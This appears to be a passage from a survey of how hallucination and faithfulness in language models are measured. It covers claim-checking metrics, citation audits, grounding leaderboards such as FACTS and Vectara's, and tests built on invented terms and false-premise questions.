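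Later researchers have tried to make the process faster or less dependent on splitting answers into claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster metric based on VeriScore. *TriQua* (2026) stores each fact as a simple core with qualifiers, such as a date or place, attached to it instead of making each qualifier its own claim. *ElementCheck* (2026) checks factual elements within the original sentence and relies less on rewriting it as separate claims. The older method is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) measures factuality with VeriScore, using GPT-5 to extract and check the claims.

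### Unsupported claims and weak evidence

A claim that a judge labels unsupported may still be true. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with the search results for each. They found 176 claims supported, nine contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore combines them with the inconclusive claims under "unsupported". The evidence contradicted only about 6% of the unsupported claims in this sample, so it is a serious mistake to read "45% unsupported" as "45% false".

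Claims were inconclusive for two main reasons. Some were too vague, such as one that referred to "a systematic review" without identifying it. In others, no search result confirmed the connection between the parts of the claim. Song and colleagues give the example that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. A search can easily confirm that he was impeached, but whether this set a precedent is a matter of historical judgement. Their judge also receives only the title and a short extract of each search result, so it can miss evidence further down the page.

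A fixed source has gaps too. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's claims that Wikipedia did not support. For seven of them, they had to read a whole page to establish that the claim was unsupported, often because the page did not mention something it would be expected to include if it were true. One of the seven was the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. For another of the 30, Wikipedia was wrong.

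Weak evidence can also lead a judge to accept a claim for the wrong reason. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence calling Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If the splitter reduces it to "Miller has been described as an architect", the search may return a page about a John Miller who designs buildings. The judge would then correctly mark the claim as supported, but based on evidence about the wrong man.

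### Short answers and F1@K

A model can raise its precision by saying less. Min and colleagues exclude refusals from FActScore, and a biography with three safe facts can score 100%. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two small models from 2023, both had a precision of about 40%, but Alpaca gave about 17 facts per biography and Vicuna about 46. Vicuna therefore gave roughly 11 more supported facts and 17 more unsupported ones, a difference that precision doesn't show. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the average number of facts and the share of refusals next to the precision.

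Wei and colleagues instead put length into the score. If an answer has N claims, of which S are supported, then:

- precision P = S / N
- recall R = min(S / K, 1)
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if no claim is supported

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs to get full credit for completeness. The table compares a short answer with a long one.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
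| Claims | 20 | 80 |
| Supported | 17 | 60 |
| Unsupported | 3 | 20 |
| Precision | **85%** | 75% |
| Recall with K = 64 | 27% | **94%** |
| F1@64 | 0.40 | **0.83** |
| F1@19 | **0.87** | 0.86 |

With K = 64, the long answer scores twice as high as the short one. Its 43 additional supported claims are useful to someone who is starting to research a subject and will check the important points. But it also has 17 more unsupported claims and is four times as long, which are drawbacks for someone who wanted a paragraph and will not check anything. A score that favours length suits LongFact, whose prompts ask for as much detail as possible, but is much less suitable for requests for a brief summary.

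Padding an answer with mostly unsupported claims can even raise its F1@K. When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (N + K), so adding claims raises the score whenever the share of new claims that are supported is more than half the current score. The short answer scores 0.40. Adding 20 claims, only five of them supported, would lower its precision from 85% to 55% but raise its F1@64 to 0.42.

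The choice of K can also reverse a ranking, as the last row of the table shows. Wei and colleagues based K on the lengths that people prefer. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims across all the models they test, so adding models that make more claims can lower another model's score. In the LongFact results that Bang and colleagues summarise, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 (out of 100) with K = 64 but only 66.4 with K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored 73.5 with K = 64, which implies about 39 supported claims per answer if its answers were all of similar length.

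The word "recall" is also misleading here. In most fields it means the share of relevant items found, but F1@K has no list of relevant items, so an answer with 64 supported but trivial claims gets full recall.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A low error rate per claim can still mean that most answers contain an error. If 5% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that a 20-claim answer has no errors is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so about 64% of such answers contain at least one error. For 80-claim answers, the figure is about 98%. To keep 95% of 20-claim answers free of errors, a model could get only about one claim in 390 wrong.

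Errors are probably not independent, since Min and colleagues found them concentrated in biographies of obscure people and in the later parts of answers. For a given error rate per claim, clustering lowers the share of answers that contain an error. A rate of 5% could mean that 5% of answers are wrong from beginning to end and the rest are perfect, or that every 20-claim answer contains exactly one error. The rate per claim therefore cannot replace a count of the answers that contain errors.

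In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked about 30 models for a biography of himself and counted the errors in each reply. The shortest, from GPT-5 nano, had no errors. The longest, from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, was about eight times as long and had at least ten. Differences between the models could also explain the gap, and one person's biography is a tiny test. But a raw count of errors favours brief answers for the same reason precision does. One model replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name, which Monperrus accepts as correct, although it told the user nothing about him.

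### Citation precision and recall

When an answer cites its sources, a tester can check each claim against the page it cites. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Suppose a report makes 10 claims that need citations. Six have one supporting citation each, two have none, and two have three irrelevant citations each. Citation recall is 60%, because six of the 10 claims are supported, and citation precision is 50%, because six of the 12 citations support their claims. Deleting the irrelevant citations would raise precision to 100% but leave recall at 60%.

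Both measures test grounding rather than factuality. Recall falls when a true claim has no citation and rises when a false claim accurately repeats the unreliable page it cites. This resembles checking whether a supplied document supports a claim, except that the model chose the document.

Reference failures (missing or misidentified sources) and content failures (real sources that do not support the claim) both lower citation precision. Software can detect most invented web addresses by trying to open them, but a person or a judge model has to read the page to find a content failure. HalluHard, a benchmark of long conversations, distinguishes reference failures from content failures.

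The presence of a citation is weak evidence that a statement is reliable. In the 2023 biographies from Perplexity, 36.0% of the supported sentences had citations, compared with 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

### News answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest human checks of cited answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. A total of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025 for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorialising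 and context. They counted an issue as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader or otherwise had a material effect on the answer.

| Significant issue | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Insufficient context | 14% |

These rates are per answer, so they will look high next to rates per claim. They also count problems other than hallucination, such as a missing link or inadequate background, so the 45% is not a hallucination rate. Even the 20% for accuracy includes outdated information, such as the answers that named Francis as pope after his death.

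Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Excluding Gemini lowers the share of answers with any significant issue from 45% to about 34%. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy issues, at 18% to 22%. Gemini often credited a broadcaster without linking to it, and the EBU suspects that the instruction to use the broadcaster's sources may have caused this. A user who asked the same question without that instruction might have seen fewer such errors.

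The journalists found both types of citation failure. Several assistants produced plausible links to pages that did not exist, including some on the broadcasters' own sites. Norway's NRK worried that readers would think it had deleted stories on controversial subjects. In one content failure, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia page about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, for statements about Pope Francis. Neither citation test catches a third problem, outdated sources. Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a real BBC article from 2006.

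The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. Among the BBC's answers alone, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The developers have since replaced the models, so the figures are better evidence of the kinds of error to look for than of current error rates.

### Research reports

AI research agents, which companies often sell as "deep research", search the web in many steps and write long reports with links. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that the typical failure of these agents is shifting from wrong answers to wrong citations.

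Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, audited about 23,000 web addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cited in answers to 100 research questions. If an address did not load, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. They classed the address as stale if they found a copy, because the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if they did not. By this measure, the systems hallucinated between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses they cited.

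The two research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with search. This gap comes entirely from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, which had the highest rate and supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, below the average for ordinary models. The two agents differ even more per report, because Gemini's cited about 113 links per question and OpenAI's about 41. A typical report from Gemini's agent had about 15 invented links, while one from OpenAI's had one or two.

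Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because they did not count a page as dead if it blocked their software. But the rates could also be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved counts as invented. When they gave three models a tool for testing links before finishing an answer, the share of links that failed to load dropped below 1% for all three, from as much as 16% for GPT-5.1. Reference failures of this kind are therefore fairly easy to prevent.

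A working link may still lead to a page that does not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations by agents answering biomedical research questions, testing both whether each source existed and whether it supported the claim. Only about 35 of the identifiers, or 0.7%, were invented. A judge found that 15.9% of the real citations, more than 700, did not support the claim. An audit that only tested whether each source existed would have missed these.

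Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced where such failures began in three open-source research systems. In each system, some language-model agents search and summarise, others write notes, and an orchestrator agent assembles the final report. A judge checked whether each sampled sentence was supported by the input to the agent that wrote it, whether that input had citations, and whether the agent had carried them over.

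Agents that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the search agent made mistakes in 3.8% of the extracts it took from single pages, but in 62.0% of the sentences in which it summarised several pages. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, meaning that nothing it had read fully supported the sentence. In the rest, the material supported the sentence, but necessary citations were missing at some stage. Low citation recall therefore does not prove that a system invented its claims, though a reader who has only the finished report cannot tell the two kinds of error apart. Human annotators agreed with the judge's exact label for 76% of 50 sentences, so the breakdown by error type is approximate.

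### True claims in misleading answers

Checking claims separately can miss an error in how they fit together. The EBU describes an answer about Peter Sullivan, a British man whose murder conviction a court quashed after 38 years. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation following his exoneration. Both events happened, but the police started the new investigation while his appeal was still in progress. The BBC journalist who rated the answer called it materially unfair to the police. If a splitter puts the exoneration and the investigation in separate claims, both pass. The error is in the word "following", so the check can find it only if the splitter keeps the two events in one claim.

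Copilot made a similar mistake when Germany's ZDF asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It mentioned his resignation as an adviser to Trump in a way that implied he resigned because of the salute. Because the answer only implied this false claim, even a careful splitter might not extract it.

Omissions are harder still to detect, because there is no sentence to check. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that says she became queen in 1553, her father excluded her from the succession, and her half-brother Edward became king in 1547. It ends with her humiliation at being declared illegitimate and never explains how she returned to the line of succession and took the throne. Its factual precision is high. F1@K would lower the score because the biography is short, but the model could regain those points by adding supported facts about her childhood,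 and the reader would still not know how she became queen. To detect the gap, a tester has to decide in advance what a biography of Mary must include.

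## Measuring faithfulness to a supplied document

Many organisations use language models to answer questions about their own documents, such as contracts, manuals and patient records. To test a model for this work, a tester gives it a text and a request, tells it to use only that text, and checks each claim in the answer against it. A true claim that the model learned in training still fails if the text doesn't support it, like the correct date that was missing from the Eiffel Tower leaflet.

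The grader already has all the evidence, so it doesn't have to search the web or account for gaps in Wikipedia. It still has to decide whether the document supports a claim, and testers disagree about how strict the grader should be.

### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that later became one of the four parts of the FACTS Leaderboard. Human raters wrote its 1,719 prompts, of which 860 are public and 859 private. Each prompt contains a document, a user's request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. In one example, the document is about robots that clean skyscraper windows, and the user asks how the robots work and what they mean for current window cleaners. A model that added the average wage of a window cleaner would fail unless the document gave the figure.

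The documents come from the web and cover fields such as finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. They average 2,500 tokens, and the longest have 32,000, or roughly 24,000 words. The requests call for long answers and involve finding information, summarising or rewriting. Jacovi and colleagues excluded requests that needed creative writing, expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. The test is therefore better evidence of how accurately a model can report a text than of how well it can analyse one.

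Judge models then grade the answers. The instructions for two of the three original judges require them to label each sentence as supported, contradictory, unsupported, or not in need of support. The instructions include a short example text, which states that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. "Bananas are green" contradicts the text, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support.

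A judge rejects an answer if it finds even one unsupported claim. Each judge's score is the percentage of answers it accepts, and the benchmark averages the judges' scores. An answer with 30 supported sentences and one invented detail therefore counts the same as one that is entirely invented. This strictness is reasonable if the reader will rely on the answer without checking it, since they could act on any sentence. But the score doesn't show whether a model's failures are small errors or complete fabrications.

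### The eligibility check

A model could do well on this test by giving answers with almost no content. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, the document is a company's annual financial report, and the user asks for the main reasons that revenue fell in the third quarter. A model could evade the question by answering, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report fully supports this answer, so it passes the grounding check, but it doesn't tell the user why revenue fell.

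The judges therefore also decide whether each answer addresses the request. An answer that doesn't is ineligible and counts as a failure, however well the document supports it. In the original version, an answer was ineligible only if all three judges agreed, so the check removed the worst answers and let borderline ones through. The check still changed the ranking. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored highest before the check, at 85.8%, but fell to 82.9% after it. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 85.6% to 83.6% and took first place.

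The check sets a minimum, and answers get no extra credit for being more complete than that. If a report gives five reasons for a fall in revenue, an answer that gives only two might well pass.

### From v1 to v2

Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts for FACTS Grounding v2 but changed the judge models. The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new ones are Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and their instructions are slightly different. Both versions use more than one judge because models tend to favour their own answers.

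Scores from v1 and v2 are not comparable, even though the questions are identical. The highest score in the v1 paper was 83.6%, from Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the v2 results from late 2025, the highest was 74.2%, from the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the lowest was 29.3%, from OpenAI's o4 mini. The drop in the highest score doesn't mean that models got worse at using documents, because no model appears in both sets of results and the new judges are probably stricter. Of the 320 answers that Cheng and colleagues used to compare judges, human raters had accepted about 252, Gemini 1.5 Pro with the old instructions accepted about 307, and GPT-5 with the new instructions accepted about 205.

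### Vectara's original leaderboard

Since 2023, the company Vectara has published a ranking of models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. It grades the summaries with its own detector, and it also sells tools that detect and correct hallucinations. The best account of the method is a peer-reviewed paper by Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) Nine of the paper's ten authors did the work at Vectara, so it is not independent, but it openly reports the detector's weaknesses.

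The detector is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, or HHEM, a small classifier that takes a passage and its summary and outputs a number from 0 to 1. If the number is below 0.5, the summary counts as hallucinated. Vectara's hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries counted as hallucinated, leaving out articles that the model being tested declined to summarise. Vectara separately reports the share of articles that each model summarised, called the answer rate.

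The original test set for Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) had about 1,000 articles from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia. The median length was about 217 words, but a quarter had 42 words or fewer, so short that a model has few opportunities for error. In a copy of the leaderboard from that November, GPT-4 has a hallucination rate of 3.0%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 3.5% and the largest Llama 2 model 5.1%. The half-point gap between the two OpenAI models amounts to about five articles, and the margin of error from sampling 1,000 articles is about one point either way. As later models improved, more of them clustered at the top, and the ranking could no longer separate them.

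HHEM also makes mistakes. Tamber and colleagues measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries it accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it catches. A detector that accepted everything would score 50%. Grading whole summaries, the open version of HHEM 2.1 scored 76.6% on summaries by older models and 64.4% on those from RAGTruth, a human-annotated dataset on which Vectara had partly trained it. It scored 52.6% on FaithBench, another annotated set, but that figure is unfairly low because the researchers chose its articles partly for disagreements between HHEM and other detectors.

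A detector that misses many errors could still rank models correctly if it missed the same share for each model. Tamber and colleagues compared the leaderboard's ranking of ten models with one based on human annotations. The two rankings differed on 16 of the 45 possible pairs. Some of the difference probably arises because the rankings were based on different articles, but it is too large to justify choosing one model over another because it ranks a few places higher. They also built FaithJudge, a grader in which a language model is given the errors that people marked in other answers about the same text before it grades a new one. Its ranking differed from the annotators' on only six pairs.

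### The newer, longer set

In late 2025 Vectara replaced the articles with a set of more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. They cover ten fields, including law, medicine and finance, and about half are complex texts, such as an excerpt from a technical manual on how a chip starts up. Under the new prompt, the model must not infer anything or use its own knowledge, and its summary must be no longer than 20% of the original. Without a length limit, a model could avoid hallucinations by copying out the article, a weakness that Tamber and colleagues concede in tests of this kind.

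Rates were much higher on the new set. They were higher for complex articles than for simple ones and generally rose with length. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Several of the strongest models of the time had rates above 10%, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, all of which can reason before they answer. Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25.

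These launch results come from Vectara's own announcement, which ends by recommending its products. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the articles are private. Vectara has no obvious reason to favour one developer's model over another's, but it sells hallucination detectors, so it benefits from high hallucination rates in general. The results also don't establish that reasoning causes unfaithful summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model too, and it had the highest score in FACTS Grounding v2 and the lowest hallucination rate of the 12 models that Tamber and colleagues list in their FaithJudge ranking. Gemini 3 Pro came fourth of 15 in FACTS Grounding v2, so a model that does poorly under Vectara's ban on inference may do fairly well when users ask more varied questions.

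### RAGTruth, a dataset of human-marked errors

Training and testing detectors like HHEM requires examples of real errors. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave 2,965 tasks to six models and had people mark the exact words in each answer that the source did not support. The tasks were answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarising news articles, and describing a restaurant or bar from a structured record and customer reviews. Two annotators read each answer independently, and a third review settled large differences. The first two annotators agreed on whether an answer had an error in 91.8% of cases, and on the exact words in 78.8%.

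They sorted the errors into four types:

| Type | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Plainly contradicts the source, for example with a wrong number or name |
| Subtle conflict | Changes the meaning, for example with a word of different severity |
| Evident baseless information | Adds details that nothing in the source supports |
| Subtle baseless information | Adds inferred details, opinions or sentiments that go beyond the source |

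In one evident conflict, a passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's answer gives 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures. A check that only looked for matching numbers would miss the error, because both numbers appear in the passage. Across the dataset, baseless additions were considerably more common than conflicts.

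The annotators marked 14,289 errors in 7,664 of the 17,790 answers. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one.

| Task | All six models | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 29.1% | 4.9% | 51.6% |
| News summaries | 29.8% | 7.8% | 46.0% |
| Business descriptions | 68.6% | 28.1% | 86.0% |
| All tasks | 43.1% | 13.7% | 61.8% |

The six models date from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. Researchers still use the marked errors to test detectors. For example, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a detection method on the question-answering part. The paper counts any answer with a marked error as hallucinated, so a small unsupported inference weighs as much as a wrong dose would.

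### Why published rates differ so much

Published rates for this kind of task run from about 3% to well over a third, and differences in model quality explain only part of the range. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% on Vectara's new set but failed 31% of the prompts in FACTS Grounding v2. Even when the grader stays the same, the rate depends heavily on the task. The table shows the percentage of answers that FaithJudge classed as hallucinated or invalid for two models.

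| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of hard articles (FaithBench) | 40% | 25% |
| News summaries (RAGTruth) | 10% | 9% |
| Questions (RAGTruth) | 5% | 1% |
| Business descriptions (RAGTruth) | 20% | 4% |
| Overall | 16% | 8% |

Tamber and colleagues left out RAGTruth texts on which none of the original six models had made an error, so even the lower rates come from fairly difficult material. GPT-4o's rate was 5% on the questions and 40% on the hard articles, so the rate someone reports for it depends heavily on which set they quote.

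Longer documents usually make the task harder, but not always. Niu and colleagues divided the news articles into three groups by length and found an average of 0.29 errors per summary for the shortest group and 0.44 for the longest. For questions and business descriptions, source length made almost no difference. They suggest that those sources are more structured, so extra length does not make them much harder to understand.

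Longer answers are a more consistent problem. In RAGTruth, longer answers generally contained more errors. FACTS Grounding requires long answers and fails any answer with a single unsupported claim, so even a model that rarely made mistakes would have a high failure rate.

The unit of scoring can reverse a comparison between models. In RAGTruth, annotators found at least one error in 401 of GPT-3.5's answers and 406 of GPT-4's, so GPT-3.5 did very slightly better by that measure. But they marked 533 errors in total in GPT-3.5's answers and 485 in GPT-4's. The unit also affects how serious the problem seems. Across the whole dataset, 43% of answers contain an error, but there are only about 0.6 errors per 100 words.

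Scores also depend on how a benchmark treats missing or evasive answers. Vectara leaves out articles that a model declines to summarise, so a model that skips the difficult ones can get a lower hallucination rate. To limit this, Vectara's list of the top 25 includes only models that summarised at least 95% of the articles. FACTS Grounding counts evasive answers as failures, so a cautious model can have a high failure rate without inventing anything.

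Some tests also count behaviour as hallucination that other tests would not. *K-FinHallu* (2026) examined 808 answers that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave to questions about Korean finance when supplied with retrieved documents, and classified 282 (35%) as hallucinations. Only 35 answers (4% of the 808) had claims that contradicted the documents, could not be verified from them or were irrelevant. Nearly all the other hallucinations were either "false refusals", where the model declined a question it should have answered, or "false acceptances", where it answered a question it should have declined. GPT-4o's 214 hallucinations included 186 false refusals, which are called over-refusals here and contain no false claim.

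Graders also differ. In Vectara's 2023 table, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has a hallucination rate of 5.6%, while RAGTruth's annotators found errors in 46% of the same model's news summaries. RAGTruth's articles are longer than Vectara's and the prompts differ, but the grader probably explains much of the gap. Tamber and colleagues tested the first version of HHEM, the grader Vectara used in 2023, on RAGTruth's summaries. Its balanced accuracy was 53.4%, only slightly better than the 50% it would get by accepting every summary.

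### Reasonable inferences

How strictly graders treat inference accounts for more of the variation, and no level of strictness is obviously correct. If a document says a shop is open from nine to five every day, few graders would object to the claim that it opens on Sundays, which follows from the text though it isn't stated word for word. But if a report says that a factory burned down in June and that revenue fell in the third quarter, a model that blames the fire for the fall in revenue is making a plausible guess. An investor might consider that a serious error if the real cause was a lost contract.

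FACTS Grounding handles such cases by instructing the judge to count a sentence as unsupported unless the document has straightforward, indisputable evidence for it. The judge may use outside knowledge only if it is "truly trivial". Vectara's instruction not to infer anything is stricter and, taken literally, would rule out the Sunday opening.

Missing information causes a similar problem. The business records in RAGTruth sometimes have an empty field, such as outdoor seating, and some models then wrote that the business did not offer the feature. Niu and colleagues count this as baseless information because the records use "no" or "false" when a business lacks something. They label these errors separately so that a tester who disagrees can leave them out. They do the same for claims that may be true but are missing from the source, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards.

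FaithBench shows how much a hallucination rate can depend on what counts as a hallucination. Its annotators labelled a summary "unwanted" if it contradicted the article or added something unsupported, "benign" if the addition agreed with general knowledge, and "questionable" if they couldn't tell. Of the 750 summaries, 396 were unwanted, 84 were benign, 67 were questionable and 203 had none of these problems. The hallucination rate is therefore 53% if only unwanted summaries count, and 73% if all three labels do. Both rates are far higher than they would be for typical articles, because these articles are unusually difficult. The ranking of the ten models also depended on which labels counted.

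The strict rule, which penalises any addition to the source document even if it is true, is safer for summaries of contracts or medical records. Niu and colleagues defend it by arguing that models often get detailed facts wrong from memory, partly because their information is out of date. A reader who has only the answer cannot tell a harmless addition from a wrong one. But for a general explanation of a news story, the rule penalises background that many readers would want.

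### When the document is wrong or conflicts with memory

A model that repeats the misprinted date in the Eiffel Tower leaflet passes a faithfulness test. The most helpful answer would probably give the leaflet's date and add that the tower actually opened in 1889. But the leaflet doesn't support that correction, so the whole answer should fail under the rules of FACTS Grounding. Vectara's prompt also forbids outside knowledge. A tester could instead allow additions that the model clearly labels as coming from outside the document. This would make grading harder but stop the test from penalising useful warnings.

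Jacovi and colleagues require that a model not use outside knowledge, even when it conflicts with the document. They acknowledge that models may have seen the documents in training, since the documents come from the web, but reply that the requests are new and that every leading model has trained on large amounts of web text. That is a good defence of using the ranking to compare models. However, when the document and the model's memory agree, a claim passes whichever of the two it came from, so a high score doesn't show that the model would follow a document that contradicted what it had learned.

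Such conflicts are common in practice. A shop may cut its returns period from 30 days to 14, or a manufacturer may change the recommended dose of a drug, while the model's training data still contain the old figure. FaithEval tests for conflicts with memory, but its passages contradict common knowledge, and there may be good reason for a model not to follow a passage that places the Olympics on Mars. A change from 30 days to 14 looks ordinary, so a model's behaviour on the Mars passage may be a poor guide to whether it will report the new returns period correctly.

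## Stress tests with questions that have no good answer

To grade an ordinary answer, a tester needs a reference answer or a source to check it against. Some tests avoid this by asking questions that have no correct answer, such as when an invented battle took place. The model should reply that it doesn't know, that the battle doesn't seem to have happened, or that it needs more information. Any date would be wrong, so the grader only has to decide whether the model abstained in one of these ways.

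Testers can write questions with no good answer by asking about something that doesn't exist, building a false assumption into the question, removing the evidence from a supplied document, or asking about something nobody knows yet. They choose these questions because models tend to fail on them, so the error rates don't estimate how often a model is wrong in everyday use.

### Things that do not exist

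The Storyhouse bookstore in HalluLens is one such item. Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 more for *PHANTOMBENCH*. About 36,900 are terms from medicine, science and law, and about 25,500 are names of events, creative works and places.

Their software derives each invented name from real ones. To make a term, it can blend parts of two words and put the result into an existing phrase. For example, it blends "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changes "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". To name an event, it joins a phrase that recurs in real names, such as "Methods in", to a rarer phrase from the same category, such as "Intelligent Human". The result, "Methods in Intelligent Human", could pass for the name of an academic conference.

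Jung and Gonen then searched for each name in Dolma, a collection of web pages, academic papers, books and other text with more than 2.3 trillion tokens. They tried four styles of capitalisation and discarded any name that appeared. Absence from Dolma is good evidence that a name is invented, but not proof, because Dolma's text ends in 2023 and may not mention a small local festival.

A more serious problem is that a new combination of real words can have an obvious meaning. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, and dermatitis is skin inflammation. It is sensible to define the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole, but the benchmark counts that definition as a hallucination unless the model makes clear that it is guessing.

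The benchmark asks four basic questions about each name: whether it exists, what it means, and what date and place are associated with it. The last three presuppose that the thing is real. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether each reply abstains, and the hallucination rate is the share of replies that do not. On a sample of 120 replies, the model agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

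Six open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the full set. Their hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Another 15 models answered questions about smaller subsets. The table gives hallucination rates on 1,060 invented terms for some of the 21 models.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
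| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 5.9% | 21.5% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8% | 13.7% | 6.9% | 14.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |

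The results depend heavily on how the question is worded. With low reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B accepted only 4.1% of the terms as real when asked directly, but it named a place for 72.7% of them when asked for one. A user who has misremembered a term will usually ask what it means or where it comes from, so results from the direct question are too favourable.

Larger models were not reliably better. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, rates generally fell as the models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. On invented names of events and works, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 10% over the four questions, while the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 27%, about the same as the smallest model.

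Jung and Gonen also report that reasoning models hallucinated more than others, which matches an earlier finding from AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets. Their own evidence is mixed. Gemma 3 12B, which they do not class as a reasoning model, did worst, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which does reason, did much better than GPT-OSS. More reasoning also lowered GPT-OSS's hallucination rates, though that comparison excludes replies it did not finish because its reasoning exceeded the length limit.

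Specialised training gave mixed results too. On medical terms, MedGemma 4B had a rate of 47.2%, compared with 90.1% for the general model it came from. BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral 7B, did worse than the original, at 76.0% against 66.8%. The legal model SaulLM also did worse than Mistral on legal terms, at 89.7% against 63.8%. A hospital or law firm can't assume that a specialised model will recognise a bogus term in its own field. All 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

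The hallucination rate also misses some errors, because a model can abstain and still make a false statement in the same reply. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that the judge had counted as abstentions. In 11 of them, the model went on to say something false about a related subject.

### Questions with a false premise

A question can also be about something real but assume something false about it. Suppose a user asks why a company's Mars division failed, but the company never had one. A good reply corrects the assumption instead of inventing an explanation for the failure.

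Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, put 110 false-premise questions to the small model that Apple provides to app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device. They counted a response as an error if the model gave a substantive answer and rated its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100. They also asked 150 answerable questions as controls.

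Apple's model made this error on 69.1% of the false-premise questions, compared with 26.4% for Gemma 3 4B, 12.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.3% for Ministral 3B, three other small models. Apple's model declined or challenged the other 30.9% but wrongly declined only 0.7% of the controls, or one in 150, so it detected some of the false premises.

With 110 questions, the 95% confidence interval for Apple's rate runs from 60% to 77%, so chance is unlikely to explain its distance from the others. The gap could still be somewhat misleading, because the test doesn't count answers below the confidence threshold, and another model could answer a false-premise question hesitantly without being counted. The grader also relies on set phrases to detect when a model declines the question or challenges its premise, so it could miss a correction in unusual words. All four models are small, so the results are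 weak evidence about the leading ones.

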